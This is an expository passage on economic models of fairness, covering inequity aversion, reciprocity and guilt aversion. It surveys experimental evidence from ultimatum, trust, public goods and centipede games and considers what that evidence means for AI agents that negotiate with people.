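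Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only if none of the competitors can make the outcome more equal by destroying some of the gains. Workers who have accepted a low wage can still do this by working less hard. In experiments where "firms" hire "workers" who then choose their effort, wages stay well above the competitive level. Better-paid workers put in more effort, so a firm that expects this has a selfish reason to pay well.

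The public goods game shows the same sensitivity to rules. If each contributed token returns 0.5 to each of four players, anyone with $\beta$ below 0.5 contributes nothing, and one such player is enough to make zero contributions by everyone the only equilibrium. The others might have cooperated without that player, but they don't want to earn less than a free rider. Only about 2.6% of groups drawn from the population would have no such player. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round, so the model is roughly right but predicts somewhat too little contribution.

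When players in an experiment by Fehr and Gächter could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything in the last round. Selfish players never pay to punish, but someone with a high $\alpha$ will do so to lower a free rider's earnings. In a group of four, one person with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.6$ can get three selfish players to contribute if each token of punishment costs less than about 0.27 tokens and each contributed token returns at least 0.4 to every member. The model doesn't strictly predict cooperation, since everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, but Fehr and Schmidt argue that people will settle on full cooperation because it is both equal and best for everyone.

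### Equality, the group average and the total

Bolton and Ockenfels published a related model in 2000, in which people compare their payoff with the group's average. With two players, anyone below the average is also behind the other player, so the two models usually make the same predictions. Their predictions differ in larger groups. In the public goods example from the first section, three contributors end with 24 tokens each and a free rider with 44, which makes the average 29. A contributor who only wants to get closer to the average could just as well take tokens from another contributor as from the free rider. Fehr and Schmidt object that people in fact punish the free rider.

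Both models fail to predict some of what people do in dictator games. Bolton and Ockenfels assume that very small departures from equality don't hurt, so a dictator who always wants more money never gives exactly half, but many real dictators do. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, utility changes linearly with the dictator's lead over the recipient, so a dictator gives half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. They can fix this by letting each extra point of lead hurt more than the last, but that makes the model less simple.

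Charness and Rabin (2002) posed a more serious challenge in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. They noticed that in the usual games, almost the only way to depart from selfishness is to reduce inequality. A responder who refuses a low offer makes the outcome more equal, but may just want to punish the proposer. So they designed 29 games that separate these motives, and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley.

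They describe a person's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs. Leaving out their term for reciprocity, it is

$$U_i = (1-w)\,\pi_i + w\,\pi_j,$$

where the weight $w$ is $\rho$ when the person is ahead and $\sigma$ when the person is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case $\rho = \beta$ and $\sigma = -\alpha$. An inequity-averse person thus puts a negative weight on the payoff of anyone who is ahead of them. Charness and Rabin's alternative, "social-welfare preferences", makes both weights positive but $\rho$ at least as large as $\sigma$. People with these preferences like larger total gains and care most about whoever has least.

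In some of the games, one person simply chose between two outcomes. The chooser's payoff comes first here.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% |

In the top row, half the participants paid 25 to put themselves 375 behind. No inequity-averse person would do this, but anyone with $\sigma$ above 1/15 would. In the third and fourth rows, the chooser could give up 100 so that the other person gained 400. People did this much more often when it left them level than when it left them behind, so relative position does matter to them.

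The bottom row is like an ultimatum offer of 20%, except that no proposer made it. Someone with $\alpha$ above 1/3, as 70% of Fehr and Schmidt's population has, should prefer to destroy everything, but none of the 36 participants did. People in these experiments seem to have been unusually tolerant, though. Even when the other player had passed up an equal split of 500 each to bring about this same choice, only 9% of choosers took (0, 0). Charness and Rabin are therefore cautious about concluding that real responders refuse such splits only out of anger at the proposer.

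Charness and Rabin also checked how often each theory was right when it ruled out one of the two options. In these dictator-style games, social-welfare preferences were right 87% of the time, selfishness 64% and inequity aversion 46%. They acknowledge that these figures depend on which games they chose to run. Across all choosers and responders, they estimated $\rho$ at 0.42 and $\sigma$ at about zero. On average, people gave considerable weight to the payoff of someone who had less than they did, and almost no weight, positive or negative, to the payoff of someone who had more.

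Still, a negotiating agent can't just replace inequity aversion with social-welfare preferences in its model of people. Someone who puts a positive weight on both payoffs accepts every positive ultimatum offer, because refusing hurts both players. To explain refusals, Charness and Rabin have to add a wish to punish unfair behaviour to their model, while inequity aversion predicts refusals without this addition.

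In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 476 utility functions using repeated dictator games with randomly drawn payoffs, instead of choosing between the motives in advance. The best function had separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt about being ahead, and altruism was largely independent of the other two. The participants were unpaid undergraduates, 73 of them in the games between people, so the exact weights may not apply to other groups.

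### Estimates of α and β

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. They put the mean $\alpha$ at 0.47, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and the mean $\beta$ at 0.33, with a corresponding range of 0.27 to 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with means of 0.85 and 0.32, so their $\beta$ was close to the pooled estimate but their $\alpha$ was almost twice as high as the pooled one. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that selective publication had produced the results.

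The estimates vary widely, however, and two of the original assumptions look doubtful. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind always hurts at least as much as being ahead, but $\alpha$ was larger than $\beta$ in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates. They also assumed that people with a high $\alpha$ have a high $\beta$, while the pooled estimates show almost no correlation between the two. An agent that sees someone refuse low offers shouldn't infer that the person will be generous when ahead.

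Estimates of $\alpha$ also depend on how researchers measure it. In games where the other player makes choices too, the raw estimates average 0.63. When one person picks between allocations, they average 0.12, and the median is slightly negative. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the view that $\alpha$ measured in a game includes a desire to respond in kind to how others behaved. This fits what Charness and Rabin found. An agent preparing to bargain should therefore use estimates from bargaining, even if choices between allocations measure dislike of inequality more cleanly.

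The estimates of $\beta$ differ in the opposite direction, averaging 0.11 in games and 0.31 in individual choices. A trusted second mover needs a $\beta$ of at least 0.3 to share, so an agent would predict sharing if it used the average from individual choices, but betrayal if it used the average from games.

### The dispute over the parameters

This much freedom in picking parameters bothered Binmore, whose defense of equilibrium we covered in the previous section. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used research on inequity aversion as a case study of how the field could tighten its methods.

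One complaint was that Fehr and Schmidt had too little evidence for the population in the table of $\alpha$ values. They chose it to fit ultimatum results, which are compatible with many different populations, and then argued that it was largely consistent with four other games. But in three of those games (the two market games and public goods without punishment), assuming that everyone is selfish already works well, so results from these games provide little evidence about whether the fairness parameters are right.

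Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model". In three later papers on employment and ownership contracts, some with coauthors, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 60% of people are selfish and the other 40% have $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the only possible population and had called the original comparison crude themselves. They used two types because solving the contract games with four would have been very tedious, and they kept the same two in all three papers. In one of the experiments, the simplified model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and an average bonus of 6.2, while the actual averages were 5.2 and 10.4. The theory was meant to explain why fair-minded people behave selfishly in the games where assuming selfishness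 already predicts behavior well.

They also criticised the alternative that Binmore and Shaked preferred, in which the framing of an experiment triggers a social norm. Such a theory can fit any result unless it specifies in advance which norm a situation will trigger. Binmore and Shaked replied that neither this response nor a separate one by Eckel and Gintis had challenged any of their factual claims. They agreed that social preferences exist, but insisted that researchers should check the data behind theories about them.

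The two populations have quite different implications for an ultimatum proposer. In the simplified one, 60% of responders accept anything and the rest require 40%, so a selfish proposer earns an average of 60% of the pie by offering either nothing or 40%. With the four-type population, offering nothing earns half as much as offering a third. The simplification may have been harmless in the contract games, but an agent that used it for bargaining could make insulting offers. The critics are right here that the choice of parameters needs more justification than convenience.

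### Types of people, and prediction across games

A stricter test is to estimate people's preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another set. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) did this with 174 Swiss university students. It sorted the students into three types, none of them purely selfish, using a statistical method that didn't assume the types in advance.

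| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to give the other person $1 | pays 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give $1 | pays 7 cents to give $1 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | roughly selfish | pays 78 cents to take $1 away |

The same students also played ten trust games, and two games in which they could reward or punish someone. Knowing a student's type improved predictions of these choices considerably over knowing only demographic and personality measures. Predictions from the three types, which need 12 parameters in total, were almost as good as those from separate estimates for each student, which need 640. An agent may therefore be able to place a stranger in one of a few types after seeing only some of their choices. Some predictions failed, such as that students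 averse to being behind would never repay trust. They did when it wasn't too expensive.

In the trust game where the second mover chooses between (70, 70) and (0, 100), a second mover who shares gives up 30 points so that the first mover gets 70, or about 43 cents per dollar. Of these types, only the strong altruists would give up that much, so 40% of people should share. Fehr and Schmidt's model leads to the same prediction, since 40% of its population has a $\beta$ of at least 0.3. At that rate, trusting earns 28 points on average, so a selfish agent should stop and take 30. But about 75% of second movers shared in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, so an agent following either model would have missed a profitable opportunity.

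The studies differed in their participants and stakes. A small error in $\beta$ could also account for much of the gap in Fehr and Schmidt's case, because another 30% of their population has a $\beta$ of 0.25, just under the required 0.3. People may also treat someone who has just trusted them better than they would treat a passive stranger, and neither calculation includes this effect.

The types explain ultimatum refusals even less well if we count only their concern for how payoffs are distributed. Nine in ten people would then accept 1 point out of 100, because they put a positive weight on the proposer's payoff as well as their own. Only three in ten would accept it in the population that Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit ultimatum results. Bruhin and colleagues' full model also includes reciprocity, but they estimate it to be weaker than concern for the distribution of payoffs.

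Students may not be typical either. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel. About two-thirds of them disliked both being behind and being ahead, a type that Bruhin and colleagues did not find among the Swiss students. An agent that serves the general public should probably expect more inequity aversion than experiments with students suggest.

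### Outside the laboratory

People care about relative payoffs in ordinary life. Fehr and Schmidt cite Clark and Oswald's study of roughly 10,000 people in Britain, which found that, other things being equal, workers were less satisfied with their jobs when people with similar characteristics typically earned more. They also cite surveys in which firms said they avoid cutting wages in a recession because they fear it would hurt morale. A later review that Fehr co-wrote reports that laboratory and field evidence agree on several such questions, including resistance to wage cuts and the effect of unequal pay on morale.

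An agent needs to know whether a person who refuses a 30% offer in an experiment will also walk away from a lopsided deal on a used car. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, call the question of whether behaviour in these games carries over to other settings "largely unresolved". This is partly because researchers haven't agreed on what the games should predict, so they can say a game was never meant to match a real behaviour that it fails to match, or find an analogy afterwards if it succeeds.

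Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore collected the real-world settings that economists themselves connect with the games. Of 52 papers in leading journals, 34 mentioned at least one setting. Social and household life came up most often, in 32% of those 34 papers, followed by political and social issues. Only 9% mentioned negotiations. Economists who use these games seldom present them as models of negotiation, although a designer of negotiating software would most like to use them that way.

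To apply the formula outside the laboratory, an agent also needs to know whom people compare themselves with. Participants in an experiment arrive as equals and receive their roles at random, so it is natural for them to compare themselves with the other players. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this may not hold elsewhere, and cite Bewley's finding that workers in non-unionised firms compare themselves only with their own firm and their colleagues there. A customer bargaining with a company's agent might likewise care less about the company's profit than about what the last customer paid. The agent would then need a different $\pi_j$, and an $\alpha$ from an ultimatum experiment would be of little help.

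## Reciprocity and the role of intentions

Inequity aversion depends only on how much each person ends up with. A responder with $\alpha = 1$ refuses 20 points out of 100 whether the proposer chose that split out of greed or had no other option. Reciprocity, as a preference, is people's wish to repay kindness and punish unkindness even when this lowers their own payoff and they expect no later benefit. It therefore depends on how the split came about.

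Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, distinguish this preference sharply from strategic reciprocity, which they call by Trivers's name, reciprocal altruism.

Even in an anonymous game played once, a single choice often doesn't reveal the player's motive. A trusted second mover who chooses 70 points each over 100 for themselves and 0 for the first mover may dislike being 100 points ahead, or may want to repay the first mover for taking a risk. Having a chance device make the first move helps separate these motives, because the payoffs stay the same but there is no favour to repay.

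### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measured kindness by comparing what a player gives with what the player could have given. Hold player $j$'s strategy fixed, as player $i$ expects it to be. Among the outcomes that $i$ can still bring about, find $j$'s highest payoff, $\pi_j^{h}$, and $j$'s lowest payoff, leaving out wasteful outcomes (those where $i$ could have made one player better off without hurting the other). The midpoint between them is $j$'s equitable payoff, $\pi_j^{e}$. Player $i$'s kindness is

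$$f_i = \frac{\pi_j - \pi_j^{e}}{\pi_j^{h} - \pi_j^{\min}},$$

where $\pi_j^{\min}$ is the worst payoff $i$ could give $j$, wasteful outcomes included. Player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = v\,\pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i).$$

Here $v$ is the value of a point and $\tilde f_j$ is how kind $i$ believes $j$ is being. Player $i$ gains from being kind if $\tilde f_j$ is positive and from being unkind if it is negative. In a fairness equilibrium, both strategies are best replies under these utilities and all beliefs are correct, including second-order beliefs (beliefs about what the other player believes).

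In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both players get 70 if they cooperate and 30 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets 0.

- Suppose both expect cooperation. Each can give the other 70 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The midpoint is 35, so cooperating has a kindness of $(70-35)/70 = 1/2$ and defecting has $-1/2$.
- Each player therefore believes the other's kindness is 1/2. Cooperating is worth $70v + \frac12(1+\frac12) = 70v + 0.75$, and defecting is worth $100v + \frac12(1-\frac12) = 100v + 0.25$. Cooperating is at least as good if $30v \le 0.5$, which means that $v$ is at most 1/60.
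- Now suppose both expect defection. Each could give the other 100 but gives 30, which again has a kindness of $-1/2$. Defecting is worth $30v - 0.25$ and cooperating is worth $-0.75$, so defecting is better at any stakes.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are thus both equilibria when the stakes are small. Simple altruism can't produce this pattern. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 30 points and raises the other's by 70 whatever the other does, so someone who puts a fixed weight on the other's payoff would make the same choice whether the other cooperated or defected.

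An inequity-averse player with $\beta$ above 0.3 would also match the other's move, so this game does not distinguish reciprocity from inequity aversion. Another of Rabin's examples does distinguish them, because the rules force one player to cooperate. A reciprocal player then has no kindness to repay and defects, whereas the inequity-averse player still cooperates. Rabin acknowledges that real people are less extreme, and that his model rules out pure altruism.

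The kindness terms in Rabin's model have an upper limit, so as the stakes grow, money outweighs them and the predictions approach ordinary Nash equilibrium. Rabin expects that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, and that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million. Rabin also proves that every game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody is kind. Even an agent that knew a person's preferences exactly would therefore need to find out what the person expected of it.

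### Games played in sequence

Rabin's model assumes that players choose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, show that it allows implausible plans when one player moves first. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the model has an equilibrium in which the second mover plans to cooperate whatever the first mover does. Experimenters have almost never seen anyone cooperate with a defector, but the first mover cooperates in this equilibrium, so the second mover never has to carry out that part of the plan.

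Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger have players revise their beliefs about each other's kindness after every move. A second mover who sees a defection must conclude that it was deliberate and unkind, so they defect too. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measure kindness in points, as the distance from the midpoint, and give each player a sensitivity $Y$. With two players, utility is the player's own payoff plus $Y$ times the product of the two kindnesses.

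In the trust game, suppose the second mover thinks the first mover expected them to share. By trusting, the first mover meant to give them 70 instead of 30. The midpoint is 50, so the first mover's kindness is 20. Sharing gives the first mover 70 and taking everything gives them 0, so the second mover's kindness is 35 if they share and −35 if they take everything. Sharing is therefore worth $70 + 700Y$ to the second mover and taking everything is worth $100 - 700Y$, so they share if $Y$ is above about 0.021.

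If the second mover instead thinks that the first mover expected to end up with nothing, trusting meant giving the second mover 100 instead of 30. The kindness of trusting is then 35, and a $Y$ of about 0.012 is enough. The model thus oddly implies that people repay trust more readily if the truster seemed to expect no repayment.

Evidence on the theory is mixed. In *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert recorded participants' stated beliefs as well as their choices, and found that second movers behaved largely as predicted. About 20% of first movers did not behave as predicted, and almost all of these were kinder than the theory predicts. But Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024), in *Reciprocity models revisited*, describe an experiment by Pelligra that varied the payoffs from not trusting, so that trusting was sometimes kind to the second mover and sometimes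 unkind. Second movers were equally trustworthy in both cases.

Falk and Fischbacher judge kindness against equal payoffs instead of a midpoint. In their model, the kindness of an action is the recipient's payoff minus the actor's, multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the actor had a real alternative. Otherwise it is $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the recipient minds an unequal outcome that nobody intended. At $\varepsilon = 1$ only outcomes matter, as in models of inequity aversion, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ only intended unfairness matters.

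For an ultimatum offer of a share $s$ below one half, the model gives a probability of acceptance:

$$p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{s}{\vartheta\rho\,(1-2s)(1-s)}\right).$$

The intention factor is $\vartheta$, and $\rho$ is the strength of the responder's reciprocity. Accepting earns the responder $s$. Refusing satisfies a wish to punish that grows with the gap between the two shares, $1-2s$, and with what the proposer loses, $1-s$. The result is a probability because the responder judges the proposer by the outcome the proposer expected, and an offer the proposer thought likely to be refused gave the proposer a smaller expected advantage.

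### The same offer with different alternatives

If intentions matter, people's response to an offer should depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* by varying the proposer's alternative to an offer of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Responders refused the 8/2 offer 44% of the time when the alternative was 5/5, but only 27% of the time when it was 2/8. Inequity aversion predicts the same rate in every version, because the responder always chooses between 8/2 and nothing for either player.

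Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, repeated the test with 50 participants and all four alternatives. The last column shows the participants' refusal rates, averaged over rounds in which a person or a computer had supposedly made the choice. The middle columns show the results of applying the two sequential models to the same offers.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Kindness as distance from the midpoint | Intention factor in Falk and Fischbacher's full model | Refused 8/2 |
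|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 47% |
| 2/8 | −3 | $\varepsilon$ | 39% |
| None (8/2 again) | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 22% |
| 10/0 | +1 | $\varepsilon$ | 19% |

Neither model predicts all of these results correctly. On the midpoint measure, a proposer who offers 8/2 is twice as unkind when the alternative was 2/8 as when it was 5/5, yet responders rejected the offer less often when the alternative was 2/8. In Falk and Fischbacher's full model, the proposer bears no blame for passing up 2/8, since choosing it would have put the proposer as far behind as the responder is now. A simpler version of their model treats passing up 2/8 the same as passing up 5/5. Responders' reactions fell between the predictions of these two versions.

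Ratings of kindness also depend on the alternatives the divider had. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of divisions of 10 francs on a scale from −100 to +100. An 8/2 split, in which the divider kept 8 francs, scored −72 when the divider could have chosen any split, −48 when the only alternative was 2/8, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when every alternative was worse for the recipient.

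Hinz and colleagues tested both kinds of model in twelve similar games with almost 500 people online. Distance from the midpoint predicted refusals poorly. The intention factor predicted them well when proposers had two options but badly when they had four, because in that model a single fair alternative can make every less generous offer count as a fully intended insult. They suggest judging intentions against all the available options, and the size of the offence by how unequal the offer is. That seems sensible for a negotiating agent, which usually has far more than two possible offers.

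### Offers that nobody chose

The alternatives may affect people for a simpler reason. A responder who sees that 5 points were possible may be disappointed with 2, without any thought of what the proposer intended. Radke and colleagues tested this by telling participants that a computer picked at random between the two options in some rounds. A human proposer would still receive the money, so a refusal would still cost someone something. (In fact a program made all the choices.)

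When the alternative was 5/5, participants refused 52% of the 8/2 offers that a person had supposedly chosen and 42.5% of those from the computer. The person's choice added about 10 percentage points. But the refusal rate for the computer's offers was still roughly 20 points higher than the average when there was no alternative, so most of the effect in this experiment seems to come from comparing outcomes. With the other alternatives, who had chosen the offer made no significant difference.

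Blount (1995) found a larger role for intentions. Participants stated the lowest amount they would accept, and that amount was lower when a random device made the offer than when the other player chose it. According to Falk and Fischbacher, people were much more likely to accept a given offer when chance had set it, although some still refused extremely unequal splits. Intentions also affect how people respond to kindness. In an experiment by Charness, workers' effort rose less with their wage when a third party or a random draw had set the wage. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) likewise found that participants responded substantially less to both kind and unkind treatment when they could not attribute intentions.

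Falk and Fischbacher illustrate the effect with $\rho = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Their formula then gives these chances of acceptance:

| Offer out of 100 | The proposer chose it | Chance chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 35% |
| 20 | 21% | 100% |
| 30 | 54% | 100% |
| 36 | 100% | 100% |

### Paying to punish

Inequity aversion can explain why people pay to punish free riders in public goods games, but so can a wish to retaliate. To separate the two motives, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which punishing could not narrow the gap between a cooperator and a defector, as when taking away one point costs the punisher one point. Inequity aversion predicts no punishment here, but 46.8% of cooperators punished defectors.

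Contributions also depend on what others do. Rabin cites a survey of single-round public goods experiments in which people typically gave 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. Falk and Fischbacher describe another experiment in which people stated how much they would contribute for each level of contributions by the others. They gave more when the others gave more, though in most cases somewhat less than the average. An agent that joins a group project with such people should therefore expect them to contribute less if it free rides, and perhaps to pay to punish it.

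The Zurich ratings and the experiment by Radke and colleagues both relied mainly on young adults in Western Europe, and people elsewhere may punish more or less readily. An agent that works across several countries should estimate people's reactions separately for each one.

### The last round and the single encounter

An agent that confuses strategic reciprocity with a preference for reciprocity will often still predict correctly in the middle of a long relationship, because both lead people to return favours. But in the last round, or in a single anonymous encounter, a strategic reciprocator has nothing to gain by returning money and keeps it, while a person who wants to repay kindness still returns it.

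Suppose an agent plays the trust game ten times with the same person and always moves first. The person shares in the first nine rounds. If the agent assumes the person shared only to protect future income, it stops in round 10 and takes 30 points. If the person would have shared again, that is 40 points less than the agent would have earned by trusting. If the agent instead trusts a strategic reciprocator, it gets 0, which is 30 points less than it would have earned by stopping. The break-even chance of sharing is still 3/7, but nine rounds of sharing are weak evidence about the tenth, because a selfish person had reason to share in them too. An adversary can exploit this by building trust and then ceasing to repay it.

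The centipede game shows what people do at such an endpoint. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes 80% of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. By backward induction, selfish players should take at once. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move version, 93% passed at the first move, 62% at the second, 35% at the third and 25% at the last. Passing at the last move costs the player money and puts them behind the other player, so a desire to repay the other player's earlier passes explains it, but strategic reciprocity and inequity aversion don't. But only about a fifth of games reached the last move, and the players in them were probably unusually cooperative. Some may also have passed by mistake.

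In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's version of the game, which has $M$ moves, the last player is sure to pass if their sensitivity to reciprocity is above $2/M$. This threshold is 0.5 with four moves and 0.1 with twenty, so a longer history of kindness should make a final favour more likely. A strategic reciprocator's last move doesn't depend on this history. An agent could therefore learn which kind of person it usually meets by comparing people's last moves after short and long relationships.

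### When the offer comes from a machine

Since people respond to intentions, an agent may not be able to rely on data about how people treat one another. The argument runs as follows:

1. People reward and punish an action partly because of the intentions they see behind it.
2. People may see no intentions in a machine.
3. The same offer may therefore have a different effect depending on whether a person or a machine appears to have made it.

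The experiments above support the claim that intentions matter, but they also show that people refuse many unfair offers that nobody intended. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that people will still react to a machine's offers, but less strongly than to a person's. It also applies to generosity, so people may forgive a machine's low offer more easily but feel less need to repay a high one.

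One objection to the claim that people see no intentions in a machine is that they may read its owner's intentions into it. Falk and Fischbacher hold that an action reveals fair or unfair intentions if the actor could have chosen otherwise and had full control over the choice. A random device lacks that control. But a company that sets its agent to earn as much as possible could have told it to split equally, and a customer who receives a low offer may blame the company. Experiments with random devices provide little evidence about this case, because nobody chose those offers deliberately. However, the company may not have foreseen the particular offer, and the customer may not know the agent's instructions.

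It also matters whether a refusal hurts anyone. Radke and colleagues point out that in most studies with computer proposers, no other person lost money when a participant refused. People may have accepted low offers from the computer because there was nobody to punish, rather than because they saw no intentions behind the offers. Measurements of how people treat AI partners, covered in a later section, have to distinguish between these explanations.

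Under Falk and Fischbacher's formula, with $\rho = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a selfish agent should offer 36 points if people treat its offers as intended and 20 if they don't. If it offers 20 and the person blames the owner, the chance of acceptance is 21% and the agent averages 17 points, instead of the 64 it would have earned by offering 36. If it offers 36 to someone who would have accepted 20, it loses only 16 points. The agent should therefore offer 20 only if it thinks the chance that the person will see an intention behind the offer is below about 25%.

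Those parameter values are only illustrative. Radke and colleagues found refusal rates of 52% and 42.5%, which imply a $\rho$ of about 0.87 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.83. The best offer would then be 28 points if people see an intention and 26 if they don't, so an agent could almost ignore the difference.

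## Guilt aversion and beliefs about expectations

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving someone less than you believe they expected. Unlike Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of reciprocity, it implies that people repay trust more readily if they believe the truster expected a share.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. In 1989 Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which utility can also depend on what the players believe. Rabin's fairness equilibrium was an early use of the idea.

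Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a traveller who tips a taxi driver she will never meet again. She has $M$ in her wallet, gives a tip of $t$ and believes that the driver expects $\tau$. Her utility is

$$(M - t) - \theta \max(\tau - t,\,0),$$

where $\theta$ is her sensitivity to guilt. If $\theta$ is above 1, every dollar she holds back from the expected tip costs her more in guilt than it is worth to her, so she gives exactly $\tau$. If $\theta$ is below 1, she gives nothing. In an ordinary game, her best tip would not depend on her guess about the driver's expectations. Here, a guidebook that changed her guess would change her tip.

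Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, defined guilt for games in general. Player $j$'s disappointment is the amount by which $j$'s payoff falls short of what $j$ expected before play began. Player $i$ feels guilty only about the part that $i$ could have prevented, which we can call $G_{ij}$. With simple guilt, $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = \pi_i - \theta_i\, G_{ij}.$$

Since $i$ can't observe what $j$ expected, $i$ has to rely on a second-order belief.

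They also define guilt from blame, which depends on what the other person can infer. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2 (if both do, they get $1 each), and Cleo will notice only that her money is gone. If she expects honesty and $\theta$ is between 1 and 2, simple guilt stops either of them from stealing alone, because $2 is worth less than guilt of $2\theta$. If they mind only being blamed, mutual honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because Cleo can't tell who robbed her and at least one of them could steal and bear no more than half the blame. An agent that works with a group may therefore get better behaviour from people who mind only being blamed if it can tell who did what.

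### Guilt in the trust game

In the trust game from the first section, a trusted second mover can share (70 points each) or take everything (100 points for themselves and 0 for the first mover). Suppose the second mover believes that the first mover expected them to share with probability $q$, and so expected to get $70q$ points from trusting.

- Sharing gives the first mover 70, which is no disappointment, so it is worth 70 to the second mover.
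- Taking everything leaves the first mover $70q$ short, so it is worth $100 - 70\theta q$.

The second mover does at least as well by sharing if

$$\theta q \ge \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

Someone with $\theta = 1$ shares if they think the first mover saw at least a 43% chance of sharing. For someone with $\theta = 0.5$ the threshold is 86%, and someone with $\theta$ below 3/7 never shares.

With $\theta = 1$, the same two people can end up in either of two opposite equilibria, depending on what they expect. If both expect sharing, $q$ is 1 and taking everything is worth only 30 to the second mover. The second mover therefore shares, the first mover trusts, and each gets 70 points. If neither expects sharing, $q$ is 0 and taking everything is worth the full 100. The second mover would keep the money, so the first mover stops and each gets 30.

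The second equilibrium looks fragile, though. A first mover who wants only money will trust only if $q$ is at least 3/7, the break-even chance from the first section. A second mover who works this out will infer from being trusted that $q$ is at least 3/7, which is just enough to make them share if $\theta = 1$. A higher payoff from stopping would strengthen this signal. If stopping gave the first mover 50 points, trusting would imply a $q$ of at least 5/7, and a $\theta$ of 0.6 would be enough to make the second mover share.

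### Promises

Guilt aversion would also explain why people keep promises that nobody can enforce. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and because the promiser knows this, breaking it causes more guilt. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with students in California.

Their first mover could stay out, which gave the players $5 each, or trust the second mover. A trusted second mover could keep $14 and leave the first mover with nothing, or could share, which here means taking $10 and rolling a die that gave the first mover $12 five times out of six and otherwise nothing. Because of the die, a first mover who got nothing couldn't be sure that the second mover had been selfish. Each pair played once. In some sessions one player could first write the other a message, and in some staying out gave the players $7 each instead of $5.

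| Fallback | Messages | First movers who trusted | Second movers who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% |
| $5 | From second mover | 74% | 67% |
| $5 | From first mover | 67% | 39% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% |
| $7 | From second mover | 47% | 49% |

Messages from second movers raised sharing by more than 20 percentage points at either fallback, while messages from first movers didn't increase it. About half of the second movers who could write made some kind of promise, and 79% of them shared, compared with 33% of the rest. Some of that gap must come from people who meant to share anyway and said so. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem.

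Inequity aversion can't explain the effect, because a message doesn't change the payoffs. Reciprocity is an even worse explanation because, as Charness and Dufwenberg point out, trusting is less of a favour when the first mover believes the promise, so the second mover has less to reciprocate.

An agent moving first could use these messages to decide whom to trust. Sharing gives the first mover $10 on average. With the $7 fallback, 83% of second movers who promised to share did, so trusting them was worth about $8.30. Trusting those who could have promised but didn't was worth $1.60. A selfish agent should therefore trust only after a promise.

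How people make the promise matters a lot. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), second movers could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they did without messages. A negotiating agent should probably not rely much on a promise that a customer makes by ticking a box. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment under a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results, so people were apparently not keeping promises to impress an onlooker.

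### Whether expectations cause sharing

Charness and Dufwenberg also asked participants about their beliefs. Without messages and with the $5 fallback, second movers who shared guessed, on average, that trusting first movers had expected a 54% chance of sharing. Those who kept the money guessed 40%. With messages from second movers, the averages were 73% and 45%. In all five versions, those who shared guessed higher on average than those who kept the money, as guilt aversion predicts.

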